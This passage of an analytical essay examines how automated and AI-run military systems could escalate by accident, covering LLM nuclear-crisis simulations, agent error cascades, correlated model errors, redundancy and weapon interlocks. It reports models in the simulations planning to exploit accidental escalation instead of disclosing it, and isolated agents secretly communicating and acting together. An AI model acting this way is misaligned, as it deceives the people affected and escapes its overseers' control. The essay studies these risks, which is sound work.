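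The branching model can also describe two opposing forces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each shot by side A draws an average of 1.5 shots from side B's machines, and each shot by side B draws 0.5 from side A's. A full round multiplies the number of shots by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so an exchange that starts with one shot by side A dies down after an average of ten shots. If both sides answer each shot with 1.5, a full round multiplies the number by 2.25, and the exchange grows. Side A can prevent this growth without an agreement by firing fewer than two shots for every three it receives. However, it does not know how many shots side B will fire in reply before the fighting starts, and its commanders may not accept losing more ships to keep the exchange small.

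Scharre's argument is convincing for weapons that have standing authority to fire at each other, such as two fleets of armed drones. It is weaker for a larger war, because missiles still take minutes to arrive, drones run out of ammunition, and leaders usually have to authorise the more destructive weapons. An automated clash would probably stay local at first, but leaders would then have to respond to a battle that none of them had ordered.

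### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The leaders might ask an AI for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis by having them play the leaders of two imaginary rival powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and ran 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both models simultaneously chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only descriptions of the options, without numbers. Each model also announced what it would do, but could then do something else.

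Payne added an accident rule to represent technical failures, miscommunication and unauthorised acts. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the simulation had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance was higher when the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as greater. The simulation told only the model whose action it had replaced that the change was an accident.

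All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game in which Payne had told the models that an enemy first strike was imminent. The accident rule imposed it the other two times, both on GPT-5.2. In one of these games, the model had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. That choice was three steps below all-out war, and three steps was the largest jump the rule allowed. In three footnotes, Payne says GPT-5.2 chose all-out war in these games, which contradicts his main text.

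Below that level, the models used nuclear weapons readily. Claude reached tactical use or higher in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side acted at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

The accident rule is the most relevant to a disordered centre. It raised at least one action in 86 per cent of the games, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. A model could have publicly announced its mistake, but Payne quotes several models that planned to exploit the accident instead, because the opponent might now think them more reckless. If leaders or their AI advisers reasoned this way after a real accidental launch, they would deliberately raise *R*.

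*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong post, objects that the published totals for each model include escalation imposed by the simulation's accident rule. Payne's summary, for example, shows GPT-5.2 reaching all-out war in 14 per cent of its games, although it never chose to. The objection is fair, even though Payne explains the two accidents in the text beside the figures. The other totals are uncertain too, because a single upward step can turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike. The post's title is less useful, because a count of two against one is far too small to establish a rate, and Payne set the frequency of accidents himself. His rule could only escalate an action, whereas a real fault might also weaken or stop an attack.

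The games' scoring is a larger problem. *AI goes nuclear* (2026), a news article, reports that a senior researcher at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, questioned whether the design encouraged escalation. Payne's description of the rules supports this concern. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and enough territory won the game, so the models had good reason to escalate.

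Time limits had a strong effect too. In open-ended games, the highest level GPT-5.2 reached was typically deploying tactical nuclear weapons without using them. With a deadline, it typically peaked somewhere between a strategic nuclear threat and a final warning. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that Payne ran every simulation in English, although other researchers have found that a model's value judgements can change with the language.

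News reports have also confused what one figure means. According to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the scenarios. Payne gives the same percentage both for games where the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and for games where at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

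The percentages come from 21 games and from models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how a real AI adviser would behave. The two accidental wars are more lasting evidence that a policy of stopping just short of all-out war is safe only if every order is carried out exactly as given, which no one can be sure of when the centre is disordered.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

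The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He wrote it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His argument depends on two properties of a system:

- **Interactive complexity:** parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see or understand.
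- **Tight coupling:** a change in one part quickly affects another, with little slack or time to intervene.

Small faults are unavoidable in any large system, and in a complex one, two or three of them will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw. If the system is loosely coupled, operators have time to work out what is happening and improvise, but if it is tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can. Perrow called the result a normal accident, meaning that it follows from the nature of the system, not that it happens often.

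Perrow also thought that no form of management could solve the problem. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, because a quick response has to follow a prepared plan. An organisation cannot fully have both. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts and therefore new interactions, as Amazon's health checks did. He concluded that countries should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

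Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied with evidence from organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. During busy flight operations on a carrier, the people who know most about the immediate problem take over from the normal hierarchy, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing if something looks wrong. Crews train constantly, and officers reward people for reporting their own mistakes. These organisations can apparently switch between central control and local judgement.

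The reply shows that management matters a great deal, but it applies poorly to an automated network. A sailor can stop a landing because there are a few seconds to see the danger and signal. If the batteries fire within a second of receiving an empty list, nobody has time to intervene. Carrier crews also learn from thousands of landings, whereas a military has no comparable experience of nuclear launches. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to support the Berkeley researchers, but he found so many near misses that his conclusion was closer to Perrow's.

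Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both sides confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, but an accident can happen even when every component does, because the specifications may not fit together. Her example is Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft lost in 1999 although the sensors and software involved both worked as designed. Investigators concluded that sensors in the landing legs had most likely sent a brief signal as the legs unfolded, and that the software had treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

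Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Designers should identify the states the system must never enter, such as having its engines off above the ground, and then make sure something prevents each one. On this view, complexity and tight coupling result largely from design decisions, so accidents are not inevitable in Perrow's sense.

Leveson's account fits the coastal network best. The navy decided that the centre would send a list every minute, that all the batteries would use it and that they could fire without waiting. It could change those decisions, and the forbidden state is easy to describe: a battery firing at a ship that only the centre's list marks as hostile. Perrow's claim is also hard to test, because a network that has run for thirty years without an accident may not have run long enough to have one. But his argument is still a good reason to doubt that designers have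 found every dangerous combination, particularly if the centre is an AI whose outputs they cannot fully predict.

### Errors that pass between AI agents

If the peripheral systems are themselves AI agents, one agent's error may spread to the next through the messages it writes. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, distinguish cascades between agents at the same level from cascades between layers, as when faulty hardware or software leads an agent to a bad decision. They expect errors to travel upwards more often, because the higher layers depend on the lower ones. To stop these cascades, they propose checkpoints at which a planning agent would reject a model's output if the model were too uncertain. They give no measurements to support this proposal, and the checkpoints would not catch a model that is confidently wrong.

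In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how far an error travels. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chains of arithmetic tasks in which each stage used the result of the one before, and put a single error into the first stage. The error corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in three-stage chains and 4.67 in seven-stage chains. These averages cover the four kinds of error that could spread.

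Obvious breakdowns were much easier to contain than plausible mistakes. When a tool such as a calculator failed, the model did the calculation itself and the error went no further. When an instruction was ambiguous, the model sometimes guessed the right meaning, and the final answer was correct in 30 per cent of runs. When the error was false information in the model's context, a conflict between agents' results or an action taken too early, no run reached the correct answer.

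Retrying did not help with these last errors. The model repeated them, and the extra attempts delayed their discovery. Chen and colleagues also tested a policy that repaired the chain from a trusted record of the correct state. Most of the apparent improvement came from the trusted record, and little from the model's ability to detect the error. This agrees with the case for giving evidence to a battery without routing it through the centre.

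The growth with length comes partly from the experiment's design, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In a chain of sums, one wrong number makes every later number wrong unless somebody corrects it. To see whether the models' behaviour also mattered, the team presented the same calculations as a loan application passing through four officials. Recovery from tool failures fell from 100 to 70 per cent, while recovery from ambiguous instructions rose to 40 per cent. The model still never recovered from the three hardest errors. Two other Claude models, one larger and one smaller, showed a similar pattern on the sums.

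A chain also cannot show how fast errors would spread through a network. Each stage passes its result to only one other, so an error can corrupt at most one more stage at each step. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *From Spark to Fire*, for the claim that errors multiply exponentially, but exponential growth requires each agent to pass errors to several others. A centre that sends one wrong result to twenty batteries corrupts all twenty in a single step, and a layer of agents under each battery would multiply the number again.

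Designers can try to reduce this spread by keeping the agents apart, but the separation may fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and acted together in July.

Separation is harder still when the agents belong to different owners. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Their advice is for companies, which can at least agree on common rules for a shared platform, whereas two hostile navies would each control only their own agents.

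## When backup computers fail together

Engineers usually guard against computer failure by installing several computers that do the same job, which they call redundancy. With a weapon, the benefit depends on how the launcher combines their signals. If it launches on a signal from any one of three computers, it still works after two of them crash, but a false signal from any one launches a missile. If it needs all three to agree, one faulty computer cannot launch a missile, but a single crash disables the weapon.

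### Counting votes

In an invented example, a battery has three channels, each with its own sensor and computer. Once a day, each channel decides whether an attack is under way. It gives a false fire signal with probability 0.001 and misses a real attack with probability 0.01. A two-of-three vote gives a false signal only if at least two channels do. If the channels' errors are independent, the probability that both channels in a particular pair give a false signal is 0.001². There are three pairs, so the probability of a false signal from the vote is about 3 × 0.001² = 0.000003. Similar calculations give the rest of the table.

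| Signals needed to fire | False launch | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel, no backup | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| One of three | 0.003 | 0.000001 |
| Two of three | 0.000003 | 0.0003 |
| Three of three | 0.000000001 | 0.03 |

A two-of-three vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single channel, while each of the other two rules reduces one kind but increases the other.

A weapon designer should usually worry more about a false launch than a missed attack, because a false launch has far more opportunities to happen. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. The two-of-three battery then fires without cause about once in 900 years and misses an attack about once in three million years. If all three channels must agree, a false launch happens about once in 2.7 million years and a missed attack about once in 34,000 years. On these figures, even a designer who considers the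 two mistakes equally harmful should require all three. A gun that defends a ship in battle is a different case, because missiles may arrive every day and one miss could kill the crew.

Deterrence planners may disagree because an enemy can choose what to destroy. If retaliation needs all three channels, destroying one prevents it, and the 3 per cent chance of a miss becomes a certainty. A two-of-three system still works after losing a channel. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Scott Sagan as saying that American nuclear forces had to be effective always, even after a catastrophic attack, and never have a serious accident or an unauthorised launch. No row in the table fully meets both demands. But a moderate chance of retaliation can be enough to deter, so the planners could hide or harden the channels and keep the stricter vote.

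If a single computer counts the votes, its own errors go straight to the launcher. If it sent a false signal once in 100,000 days, that would be over three times as frequent as false launches from the vote itself. Using several counters avoids that weakness, but they can disagree if a faulty channel sends "fire" to one and "hold" to another.

### Agreement despite a Byzantine computer

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that if messages are unsigned, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 computers in total to reach agreement when *f* of them have Byzantine faults. Tolerating one faulty computer takes four computers, and tolerating two takes seven.

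To see why three are too few, consider a centre and two batteries, North and South, with at most one of the three faulty. Agreement has to meet two requirements:

1. All working batteries follow the same order.
2. If the centre is working, they follow the order it sent.

Suppose the centre is working and orders both batteries to attack. South is faulty and tells North that it received "hold". North now has "attack" from the centre and a report of "hold" from South. North must still attack, because the centre is working.

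Now suppose the centre is faulty. It sends "attack" to North and "hold" to South, and South truthfully reports "hold" to North. North has the same two messages as before and cannot tell which machine is at fault, so it must again attack. By the same reasoning, South must follow the "hold" it received from the centre. The two working batteries follow different orders, which breaks the first requirement.

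The proof extends to larger groups. If six computers could tolerate two faulty ones, then three computers could tolerate one by each imitating two of the six, but the proof shows that three cannot. Lamport and colleagues also show that agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes takes just as many computers as agreeing on the exact time.

A third battery, East, solves the problem. Each battery relays the centre's message to the other two, then takes the majority of the three versions it has. If South is faulty, North and East each have two correct versions and one false one. If the centre is faulty, all three batteries are working and have the same three versions, so they reach the same result. The coastal network has 21 computers, including the centre, so in principle its working machines could agree despite six faulty ones.

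Digital signatures remove the need for the extra machine. South can no longer fake an order from the centre, because it has to pass on the signed original. If North receives both "attack" and "hold" with the centre's valid signature, the centre must be faulty. Both batteries then have the same pair of orders and apply the same prearranged rule for choosing between them. The method works for any number of faulty machines, provided that messages between working machines arrive and that a receiver can detect when a message is missing. In the paper, the default when no order arrives is to retreat, which for a battery would mean holding fire.

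The requirement to obey a working centre is also worth reconsidering, because it counts a refused order as a failure and a navy might accept some refusals. If North and South attacked only when their two versions of the order matched, a faulty centre could not make just one of them attack, even without signatures. However, a faulty South could then stop North from obeying a genuine order.

Computers can agree on a message that is false. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and their method guarantees only that all the processors use the same ones. They recommend several radars as well as several computing sites for a missile defence system. If the centre sends all twenty batteries the same empty list of friendly ships, the batteries will compare their copies, find no contradiction and accept the list. Agreement can also make the outcome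 worse. Suppose the centre tells ten batteries that a freighter is friendly and the other ten that it is hostile. If each battery acts on its own message, at most ten will fire. If the batteries vote and "hostile" wins, all twenty will treat the freighter as a target.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Voting works so well in the first table because the channels fail independently. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the DC-10 airliner as the classic example of backups that failed together. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems, and an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held the lines for all three.

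Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they often describe the risk with a number called the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also strike its partners. Suppose each of two computers fails with a probability of 0.001, and 10 per cent of those failures have a shared cause. The probability that both fail is then

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

If two computers each have a 0.001 probability of failing, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001² = 0.000001. If a tenth of each computer's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, that probability rises to about 0.0001, a hundred times higher.

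The next table applies the same 10 per cent to both kinds of error in the three-channel battery, and assumes that a shared cause affects all three channels.

| Signals needed to fire | False launch, independent | False launch, 10% shared | Missed attack, independent | Missed attack, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.003 | 0.0028 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Two of three | 0.000003 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
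| Three of three | 0.000000001 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.028 |

The two-of-three battery now fires by mistake about once in 27 years instead of once in 900. Requiring all three channels to agree barely lowers that rate, because a shared cause produces all three false signals at once, and it still misses over twenty times as many attacks as the two-of-three vote. The case for unanimity in the first table depended almost entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently.

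The navy would find it hard to measure the shared part when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable software. To be 95 per cent confident that a battery's false-launch probability is below 0.000003 per decision, the navy would need about a million decisions without a false launch. At one decision a day, that would take more than 2,700 years. Simulated tests run much faster, but they include only situations the testers thought of.

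### Twenty-seven programs for launching an interceptor

Programs can fail together without sharing wiring or memory, because people who write them separately can make the same mistake. In the 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification and a vote decides between the results. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

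Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of an older, heavily tested program.

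The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed more than 0.1% of the tests. But more than one version failed in 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 127 expected if the versions had failed independently. In two tests, eight versions failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of the points. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also had faults in common with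 others.

In the published counts, an average version failed in about 702 tests. In an average group of three versions, two or more failed together in about 37 tests, so a majority vote would have been roughly nineteen times as reliable as a single program. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened in only about one test, and the vote would have improved reliability more than 600-fold. N-version programming therefore worked, but a navy that relied on the usual calculation, which assumes independence, would have badly overestimated its safety.

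The experiment has limits. Students wrote the programs, which had between 327 and 1,004 lines, far fewer than most military software. A program "failed" if any of its 241 results was wrong, and only one of those results was the decision to launch, so the failure counts do not show how often the programs would have launched wrongly. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson later responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A single experiment cannot supply a beta factor for other systems, but this one is strong evidence that programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently.

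One explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. If so, having teams use different programming languages or work in different offices would not help much. In a follow-up analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) likewise concluded that minor differences in how teams develop the software would probably do little to reduce coinciding failures.

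### Ariane 5's identical units

The European rocket Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement, on its first flight on 4 June 1996. Both ran the same program, with one active and the other ready to take over. The rocket veered off course less than 40 seconds after the flight began, broke up and destroyed itself.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to software reused from Ariane 4. One routine was useful only before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It converted a value related to horizontal speed into a format whose maximum was 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value no longer fitted, and the error shut down the active navigation unit. The main computer tried to switch to the backup unit, but that had shut down for the same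 reason one 72-millisecond computing cycle earlier. The main computer then treated a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

Shutting down a unit after an error makes sense if the error comes from a random hardware fault, because the other unit probably doesn't have the same fault. The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. In this case the rule shut down two physically sound units, and adding more identical units would not have helped. Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's planned flight path, although the board found that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

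ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advises that sensors such as these should never stop sending their best estimate. This fail-operational design suits a rocket, but a channel that controls a weapon launcher should be fail-safe and withhold its vote when it detects an error of its own. Knight and Leveson describe a fail-safe system at Swedish State Railways, which used two separate programs to control signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. This protected trains from any error that made the programs disagree, but not from the same error in both.

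### Language models that make the same mistakes

A navy with an AI centre might buy backup models from different companies, hoping that their errors are independent. Asking one model the same question repeatedly averages out its random errors but not its consistent ones, which a different model might not share. Researchers have measured how much the mistakes of different models differ.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. On another set of questions, 349 models agreed on 42 per cent of their shared errors, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models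 also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A navy that bought the best model from each supplier might therefore get less diversity than it expected.

Comparing the models with random picking makes them look somewhat more alike than they are, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. People taking the same test would presumably also agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. But the reason two channels agree on a mistake makes no difference to a battery that counts their votes.

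*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on an actual vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. By contrast, fifteen independent models that were each right only 70 per cent of the time would have a correct majority on 95 per cent of questions. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model that was.

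AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Averaging three equally good forecasters with that correlation reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. For human forecasters, the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

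Confidence may not reveal the shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult questions. On six questions, all four models were wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model made the same mistake, both tended to be confident. The sample is small, and at least one of the comparisons was not statistically significant. Agreement between models from different companies is still some evidence that they are right, since the Colombian majority was right more than four times in five, but it is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. The paper goes too far in warning that such agreement is not evidence.

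Answering exam questions and making forecasts are very different from reading a radar picture, so these percentages should not go into a formula for missile batteries. They are still a good reason not to assume a beta factor near zero. They also make it harder to carry out Xing and Lin's proposal that AI agents cross-check their conclusions by several independent methods of reasoning, because several language models may not count as independent methods.

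The same question now arises for ordinary software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification, because language models have made programs so cheap to write. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 different students wrote the versions. If one model wrote them all, its misunderstandings could end up in every version.

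### Sagan's warning about adding more

So far, the worst that an extra computer has done is fail to help. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that redundancy can make a system more dangerous. He was writing about proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Norman summarises his three reasons:

- **Common-mode errors:** one event can defeat all the supposedly separate protections. An extra guard might also be working for the attackers.
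- **Shirking:** people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. Norman suspects this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because of switches installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it.
- **Overcompensation:** people take more risks because they believe the system is safer.

Commanders of the coastal batteries could easily overcompensate. Suppose a single channel has a 0.001 chance of a false signal a day, and the commanders cautiously grant standing authority to fire on only one day in fifty. The chance of a false launch is then 0.00002 a day. The navy installs two more channels and calculates, assuming independence, that the chance of a false signal has fallen to 0.000003 a day. Reassured, the commanders grant standing authority every day. If a tenth of the failures actually have a shared cause, the chance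 of a false launch is now 0.0001 a day, five times as high as before the navy added the channels.

Bunn (2004), replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that whether redundancy backfires depends on how strong these effects are, and that no public data existed on this. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a model in which one guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 5 per cent of its current value, adding guards quickly made the force almost perfect. He also noted that a larger force can require two people for any critical act, which helps against a traitor.

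Later work has not settled the matter. The simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation's results also depend on how strong its author assumes the effects to be. Yellman (2006), drawing on experience with airliner engines, argued that an earlier article in the same journal, probably Sagan's, had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Bunn's suggestion of measuring the effects in mock attacks seems the best way forward. A navy could do the same by feeding its crews false alarms in exercises and comparing how many they catch with one computer and with three.

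### Different and simpler channels

A better way to guard against common-cause failure is to make the channels different on purpose. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for ways in which several parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance. For a coastal battery, this would mean using different sensors and methods, not just different suppliers. An AI model could interpret the radar picture while a short conventional program checked the ship's speed and position, and an officer looked at the ship through a camera whose pictures did not pass through the centre.

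An independent channel can be useful even if it is much less accurate. Suppose the battery fires only when two channels agree. With two similar AI models, each with a false-signal probability of 0.001 and a tenth of its failures shared, a false launch has a probability of about 0.0001. If a crude but truly independent detector replaces one of the models and gives a false signal one time in fifty, the probability falls to 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002. The detector is twenty times as prone to false signals as the model it replaced, but the pair is five times as safe. (A crude detector may also miss more real attacks, so the exchange makes most sense where a false launch is the worse mistake.)

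Simplicity helps because engineers can examine a small program line by line and sometimes test every possible input, which they cannot do with a large language model. A simple device also has fewer parts that could fail for the same reason as the AI.

Different channels can still face the same difficulty. A storm may clutter the radar while fog hides a ship's flag from the camera. The channels can also share a bad rule. If the navy has programmed every channel to treat any ship missing from the friendly list as an enemy, three channels that work perfectly will produce the same decision to fire on an unregistered fishing boat.

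## Barriers between a computer's command and a weapon

When three computers all command a launch against an unregistered fishing boat, adding a fourth computer is unlikely to prevent it. The battery needs a barrier between the computers and the launcher that can stop a launch regardless of the computers' commands.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, showed what can happen without such a barrier. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and at least three died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported that an older model, the Therac-20, had one of the same programming errors. That model also had hardware interlocks that worked independently of the software, so the error blew fuses but injured nobody. The manufacturer left those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

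If a safety check runs inside the central AI, the disorder that produces a wrongful firing order may also disable the check or feed it false data. The last barrier therefore needs its own source of evidence, and the central AI should not be able to reset it.

### Accident, misuse and mistake

An unwanted nuclear explosion can come about in several ways, and a barrier against one of them may do nothing against another:

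- In an accidental detonation, a weapon goes off because of a crash, a fire or a stray electric current.
- In an unauthorised launch, a person without the right to fire a weapon does so, or a machine fires it by itself.
- In a mistaken but authorised launch, the person entitled to give the order gives it because of false information.

A launch commanded by a disordered centre doesn't fit neatly into this list. It is unauthorised in substance, because nobody has decided on it, but the command may have every feature of a genuine one, in which case the weapon's locks will accept it.

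### How American warheads resist accidents

Until the late 1950s, American crews could keep a bomb's nuclear material in a separate capsule and insert it shortly before use. A crash before then might set off the conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. The sealed-pit weapons that followed contain their nuclear material from the day of manufacture. They are easier to maintain and can go on missiles, but any accident now involves a complete bomb.

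After several accidents, the military set numerical limits in 1968, as Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, recounts. In ordinary storage and handling, the chance of a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. In an accident it must not exceed one in a million. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of the complete weapon, developed three principles to meet these limits:

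- Isolation: a barrier surrounds the circuits that can set off the weapon and keeps electrical energy out.
- Incompatibility: the signal that lets energy through is unlike anything that a crash, a fire or ordinary wiring would produce.
- Inoperability: in a severe accident, some part that the weapon needs in order to explode breaks permanently before the barrier does.

The Nuclear Weapon Archive compares the barrier to a moat and its switch, called a strong link, to a drawbridge. The strong link blocks the path across the barrier until it receives the distinctive signal, and it is tough enough to keep blocking it in most accidents. A weak link is the part that breaks first. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which must break long before the steel around it starts to melt. A fire hot enough to ruin the strong link should already have destroyed the weak link, and without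 the weak link the weapon cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

Donnell (2011) explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that this design should keep the weapon safe whether or not its designers thought of a particular combination of fire, crushing and stray current. The designers therefore rely on properties such as the melting point of a material. Similarly, nobody can list every form that disorder in a navy's AI might take, but a launcher that needs a metal key from an officer's safe stays locked in all of them.

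Sandia engineers also use several safety devices in series. Wolfgang explains that it is almost impossible to verify that a single device has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, since the tests would use up far more parts than the weapons need. Two independent devices that each fail once in 1,000 times have the same chance of both failing, and engineers can test those. A shared cause of failure would undo much of the benefit, as it does with backup computers.

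The accident record can't confirm the limit either. The United States counts 32 nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If the risk had been one in a million per accident, the chance of at least one explosion would have been about one in 31,000. But 32 accidents without an explosion are also statistically compatible with a risk as high as 9 per cent per accident. The record is even weaker evidence because some of the weapons contained no nuclear material. Confidence in the limit has to come from the design and from people who check it. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories specify separate funding and management for the assessors, so that they do not answer to the designers.

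The distinctive signal is what Donnell calls an unambiguous indication of human intent only if a person has to produce it. If the navy stored the signal's pattern in the central AI to speed up launches, the signal would show only that the central AI had sent it. A disordered central AI could send the pattern perfectly, although a fire would still be very unlikely to imitate it.

### Two bombs over North Carolina

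On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. Both had switches set to "safe". Neither caused a nuclear explosion, but one went through most of the steps of a real attack.

As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out pins that only the crew were meant to remove. The first bomb then behaved as if the crew had dropped it. Its internal power came on, its pressure switches and timer worked, its parachute opened, and it sent a firing signal when it hit the ground. The signal had no effect because the arming switch was still on "safe".

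The second bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb hit the ground before completing the sequence. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the impact turned the bomb's arming switch to "armed". The impact also broke the switch's electrical contacts, which the bomb needed to explode.

People still disagree about how close the first bomb came to detonating. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes an internal Sandia film in which an engineer says that some could argue the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that every switch operated except one. Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia, took the more pessimistic view in a 1969 memorandum. The Independent's *Revealed* reports that he found three of four safety mechanisms had failed and concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough to carry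 on airborne alert.

The optimists are right that the switch was there to prevent an explosion and did so. But the film also mentions some thirty other incidents in which a switch of this kind moved to "armed" by accident. A simple low-voltage current could turn it, and Jones thought it credible that a short circuit in a disintegrating aircraft would supply one. Nobody can turn thirty incidents into a probability without knowing how many switches were in use and for how long. The second bomb is better evidence for Jones, because the same crash did move its switch. (The accounts also conflict on whether that bomb's conventional explosive went off. A 1987 Sandia review says it did, but Wolfgang says neither bomb's did.)

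The bomb's four safety mechanisms gave less protection than their number suggests, because three of them (the pins, the pressure switches and the timer) responded to the physical events of being dropped. A bomb that falls by accident goes through nearly the same events as one dropped on purpose, so a single cause removed all three barriers. The arming switch held because it needed a current from the cockpit. Sandia's remedy for this weakness was the distinctive signal, which neither a fall nor a short circuit is likely to produce.

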